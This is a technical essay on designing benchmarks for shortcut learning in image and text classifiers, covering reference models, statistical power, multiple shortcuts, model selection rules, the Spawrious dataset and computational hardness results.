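An easy first check is to train a model on the shortcut alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, does this with the articles' metadata, much as earlier researchers trained language-inference models on the hypothesis alone. The audit treats success as a warning about the dataset, but a dataset belongs in a benchmark about shortcuts only if models succeed on this check with no duplicate records shared between the training and test sets.

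With pictures, the designer has to isolate each kind of information first. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) shrinks each photograph to 8×8 pixels to keep mainly its colours, blacks out the person to keep the background, and lists the detected objects. Objects had the strongest correlation with the gender label, while lighting predicted it at close to chance level on three of the datasets.

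A model may not use a feature even when it correlates strongly with the label. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose surface patterns in text, then to rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Ten patterns passed its statistical tests on MultiNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, on six. Neither network relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of its associated label tenfold.

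In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, six did not keep the correct label. Many rewrites also removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. A benchmark with artificial shortcuts can isolate each effect by changing one shortcut at a time.

Adding a shortcut is sometimes easier than removing it. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, so *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lays a similar watermark over every validation picture. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the loss probably came from something other than the shortcut, such as the watermark covering part of the object. A shift towards the shortcut's own label is better evidence that a model uses the shortcut than a fall in accuracy is, which is why Hidayat counted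 answers that matched the background.

It also helps to measure whether a model has learned the stable feature, because a weak response to the shortcut could just mean that the model has learned less. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) measures this for thirteen methods on handwritten digits with a marker added as the shortcut. It reports AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. ERM and one alternative, MMD-mean, scored almost the same on the digits themselves (0.977 and 0.981). But MMD-mean responded to the marker only about a hundredth as strongly as ERM did, and when the marker's relation to the label was reversed, MMD-mean scored 0.734 and ERM scored 0.215.

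The third check gives a clear result for that experiment, because the marker alone has an AUC of 0.15 in the test. Milder shifts are harder to judge. ERM can beat the stable rule even after a shift that makes the shortcut the worse feature, as in the calculation with two noisy features, and the headroom is then negative.

### Building the reference model

The reference model should have the same architecture and number of training examples as the ERM model, but no access to the shortcut. Converting the pictures to greyscale removes the shortcut from Colored MNIST. For photographs of animals, one can cut the animals out of their backgrounds and either use them alone or paste them onto random landscapes. Software now does most of the cutting. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that an image-segmentation model failed to find the dog in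 fewer than 0.1% of the pictures in one dataset.

The amount of training data changes how much room there is for improvement. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several models on Colored MNIST and tested them out of distribution. The third row shows a model that receives coloured pictures but is penalised during training for encoding colour.

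| Model | 500 training pictures | 2,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Colour suppressed during training | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Greyscale reference | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The headroom between ERM and the greyscale model shrinks from 13 points to 3 with four times the data. Zhou and colleagues warn that the greyscale model has an easier input, so its lead is not due only to the shortcut. ERM trails the colour-suppressing model by only 5.5 points, and by 1.5 with the larger dataset. But that model may not have removed colour completely, so the shortcut's true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

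### How much headroom is enough

Suppose ERM scores 91%, the reference model scores 94%, and repeated runs of a method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three seeds per method, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of

$$1.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\approx 1.2\ \text{points}$$

At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.4 points here. The headroom is only 3 points, so even a method that removed the shortcut's influence entirely would have about a 69% chance of beating ERM by a statistically significant margin.

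If ERM scores 71% instead and everything else stays the same, the headroom is 23 points.

| | ERM at 91% | ERM at 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 3 points | 23 points |
| Difference detectable with 80% power | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Chance of detecting a method that closes half the gap | 23% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of separating methods that close 50% and 70% of the gap | 8% | 96% |

More seeds would help the first benchmark, but it would need 16 per method to detect a method that closes half the gap, and about 100 to separate the methods in the last row.

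These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the standard deviation were known. If the researcher has to estimate it from the same three seeds, the detectable difference rises to about 4.6 points. Training runs may also vary more when ERM fails. At a standard deviation of 6 points, the detectable difference would be about 14 points, which is still less than a headroom of 23 points.

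The spread across seeds also doesn't measure the error from a small test set. If the worst group has 65 pictures, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3.7 points, however many networks the researcher trains. Methods tested on the same pictures share some of that error, but new pictures could still change how they rank.

A benchmark can have enough headroom to separate methods from ERM but not from each other. *UNMASK* tested BERT on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a poor guide to the label. Two methods that train the classifier alongside a simple model of the shortcuts scored 65.0% and 63.8%, against about 52.4% for ERM. The two methods differ by 1.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, because their scores have standard deviations above 4 points over three seeds.

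### Varying the strength of the shortcut

Testing a method at a single setting of the shortcut can make it look useful or useless. Hidayat's ensemble gained 17 points with eight photographs per digit, but little with four or 64. Zhou and colleagues report a similar effect on photographs. When they removed a strong bias from the training data, GroupDRO's lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy fell from 9 points to 2 on CelebA, and from 11 points to 3 on Waterbirds. The lead shrank mostly because ERM improved, by 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds.

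If a benchmark uses only one shortcut strength, the designer's choice of that strength partly determines which method ranks first. It is therefore better to run ERM, the reference model and each method at several strengths, from one where ERM follows the stable feature to one where it fails, and to publish the results at every strength.

Varying how strongly a shortcut correlates with the label usually changes other properties of the shortcut too. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut also became easier to extract as this correlation increased. To separate the two effects, a designer can hold the correlation fixed and change the shortcut's size or contrast.

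### Repeating the checks for each network

Headroom depends on both the network and the dataset. On HANS, RoBERTa trained with ERM scored 74.5%, about 22 points more than BERT, and the better of the two methods just described improved it by 4.1 points, compared with 12.6 for BERT. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower than BERT's, at 55.7% against 59.0%. RoBERTa's stronger pretraining helped with word overlap but not with mentions of demographic groups.

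The best method changed with the task too. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups did best on CivilComments, but on language inference it matched ERM for RoBERTa and lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. So the checks need repeating whenever the network or the task changes, and any ranking of methods needs to state which network and task it used.

### Including more than one shortcut

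Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* demonstrates this with UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto backgrounds with another object beside them. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and object are independent given the type of car, so both mismatch it in only 0.25% of the pictures.

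The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's in-distribution scores and reported drops. GroupDRO needs shortcut labels, and the labels it received differ between rows.

| Method | In-distribution | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
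| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

When trained with background labels, GroupDRO scored about 10 points higher than ERM on pictures with a misleading background, but 17 points lower on pictures where only the object was misleading. On a benchmark that measured only the background shortcut, this would look like a success. Worst-group accuracy over all the groups would also hide the loss, because both shortcuts are misleading in the worst group, where accuracy rose by 11 points. The paper therefore reports the drop for each shortcut separately.

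ERM's results show why altering one shortcut at a time can underestimate how much a model relies on shortcuts. Its accuracy fell 15 points when only the background was misleading and 11 when only the object was, but 69 when both were. As long as one shortcut still pointed to the right class, it could make up for the other.

Recording more attributes does not solve this by itself. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* points out that earlier evaluations with several labelled attributes did not test whether models had learned those attributes as shortcuts. Each attribute needs to go through the first two checks.

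### Fixing model selection in advance

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On their version of Colored MNIST, IRM led by half a point under one rule and by ten points under another. A designer who sees both results before choosing a rule can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want.

The rule should state which data the researcher may use for selection, how many settings each method may try, and whether shortcut labels are available. It should also cover pretraining, which *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* notes is missing from the usual definition of domain generalization. If the shortcut is reversed in the final test, the rule can reserve a validation environment where the shortcut is uninformative, as Zhang and colleagues did.

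*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a benchmark that standardises networks, data splits, hyperparameters and model selection for nine methods on six datasets. Standard hyperparameters make a comparison easier to reproduce, but they can favour the methods they suit, so it is usually fairer to give each method an equal tuning budget.

### Spawrious, a benchmark with adjustable difficulty

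*Spawrious* applies several of these ideas. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six landscapes, all made by an image generator. A captioning model helped to filter out pictures without a visible dog. The classes are equal in size, so a method cannot beat others just by rebalancing them.

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own landscape, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show every breed in one shared landscape. In the test, the dogs appear in different landscapes, mostly ones that belonged to other breeds. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two landscapes in training, the other two breeds share two different ones, and the two pairs of breeds swap landscapes in the test.

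Each version has three levels of difficulty. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Version | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | CORAL, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7 | 71.3 | 79.7 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5 | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4 | 53.1 | 65.2 |
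| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

The levels differ in which breeds go with which landscapes. All three one-to-one levels use the same 97% and 87%, so the shortcut is no more predictive at the hard level than at the easy one. The final splits were chosen by looking at ERM's performance, and no theoretical reason is given for the differences. With ResNet-50, ERM did worse on the medium many-to-many task than on the hard one.

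The ranking of methods also depended on the network. MMD-AAE, which matches the distribution of features across environments, had the highest average with ResNet-18, almost 9 points above ERM. With ResNet-50, the two differed by 0.04 points.

It is hard to tell how reliable these gaps are, because the units of the errors reported with the scores are unclear. The errors range from 0.00 to 0.09. If they are percentage points, repeated training runs agreed implausibly well. If they are fractions, ERM's score on the hard one-to-one task has an error of 9 percentage points, which is larger than CORAL's lead on that task.

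The many-to-many version is also a flawed test of invariant learning, because each pair of breeds always appears with the same pair of landscapes in both training environments. Comparing the environments therefore can't reveal that the landscape is an unreliable way to narrow the choice to two breeds. Zhou and colleagues prove for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the stable features if the shortcut has the same relation to the label in every environment. CORAL's 12-point lead on the medium task must come partly from other effects of its penalty.

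*Spawrious* reports in-distribution accuracies of 98% to 99%, but these cannot replace a reference model, because the background helps networks classify those pictures. Networks trained on dogs cut out from their backgrounds would give a better estimate of the room for improvement.

### Should ERM have to fail?

Bell and colleagues say a benchmark has to make standard training fail, because the methods under test are supposed to correct that failure. They require this partly because two earlier comparisons, including DomainBed, found well-tuned ERM surprisingly robust. The power calculation supports the requirement, because without a sizeable failure, differences between methods are too small to distinguish from noise.

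One objection is that the requirement selects unusual tasks. If a designer tries twenty splits and keeps those where ERM does worst, the results cannot show how often ERM fails in practice. Some of the chosen splits will also look hard partly because ERM's training runs were unlucky. ERM's original score is then too low, which unfairly favours methods that weren't used to select the splits. Retraining ERM with new seeds after choosing the splits removes this bias, but the tasks remain unrepresentative.

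The requirement can also hide harm that a method does on other tasks. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* used UrbanCars to test a method that discards training pictures until all groups are the same size. Given labels for both shortcuts, the method raised accuracy from 28% to 65% on pictures where both shortcuts were misleading. But its in-distribution accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ERM. On a task where ERM did not use the shortcuts, discarding that much data would probably lower accuracy without any benefit.

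Control tasks on which ERM succeeds can reveal such losses. Animals vs. Plants is one, since the continent is hard to read from the picture. Classifying IMDB film reviews is another. *UNMASK* tested eight strongly predictive word patterns in these reviews and found that BERT depended on none of them. In a single run of each, two methods for removing shortcuts scored 91.9% and 92.0%, and ERM scored 92.1%. However, the words also express the sentiment being classified, so an edit that preserves the sentiment has to replace them with something similar. BERT may well use such words without depending on any particular one.

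A tie on a control is weak evidence of safety if the control has few runs. With the standard error of 1.2 points calculated above, the 95% interval around a tie extends about 2.4 points each way, so a loss of 2 points is still possible. The designer should state beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and run enough seeds to rule out a larger one.

It seems best to rank methods on tasks where ERM fails and to use tasks where it succeeds as controls. The controls reveal harm that the ranking tasks miss, but they don't make the ranking tasks representative. Estimating how often shortcuts cause trouble therefore requires a separate sample of tasks, chosen without looking at ERM's score.

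### Tasks that no efficient method can solve

A benchmark may not separate methods even if ERM fails on it and the headroom is large. Zhou and colleagues describe tasks that contain enough information to find the stable feature, but finding it would take too much computation.

They hide a stable pattern in a few of many inputs and add a shortcut equal to

$$W=\mu_e Y+\text{noise}$$

where $Y$ is the label and $\mu_e$ differs between environments. Two environments are enough. A search through all candidate patterns, scoring each by how well it predicts and how much its relation to the label varies, finds the stable one from a moderate number of examples. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, and which comes close to the stable pattern from the same data, would also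 solve a problem that they assume to be hard.

A reference model given the hidden pattern would do well on such a task, so the headroom could be large. But every efficient method would miss the pattern, so a ranking of their scores would not reflect any ability to recover it.

The result concerns the worst case and depends on an assumption about hardness. The assumed hardness resembles that of known problems, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from them. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. Those simulations typically had 20 inputs, 4 of them stable, so there were only 4,845 combinations to try. With 1,000 inputs, 4 of them stable, there would be about 41 billion.

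Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, had already proved a related result for linear regression. Deciding whether some set of inputs has the same nonzero regression coefficients in two environments is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. ERM needs only one regression on the pooled data, while a direct search for an invariant predictor has to consider every subset of the inputs, and there are more than a billion subsets of 30 inputs.

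Neither proof shows that photographs are this difficult. Zhou and colleagues list conditions that make the problem tractable. One is that the shortcut's correlation with the label changes visibly between environments, and they suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds come close to meeting it. They recommend measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. In one of their linear models, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of a similar measure, so halving that measure quadruples the number.

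A designer can also include a method that receives extra help, to check that ordinary training can solve the task. On UrbanCars, one method given labels for both shortcuts stayed within about 2 points of its in-distribution accuracy when either or both shortcuts were misleading. Its in-distribution accuracy was 89.0%, almost 9 points below ERM's.
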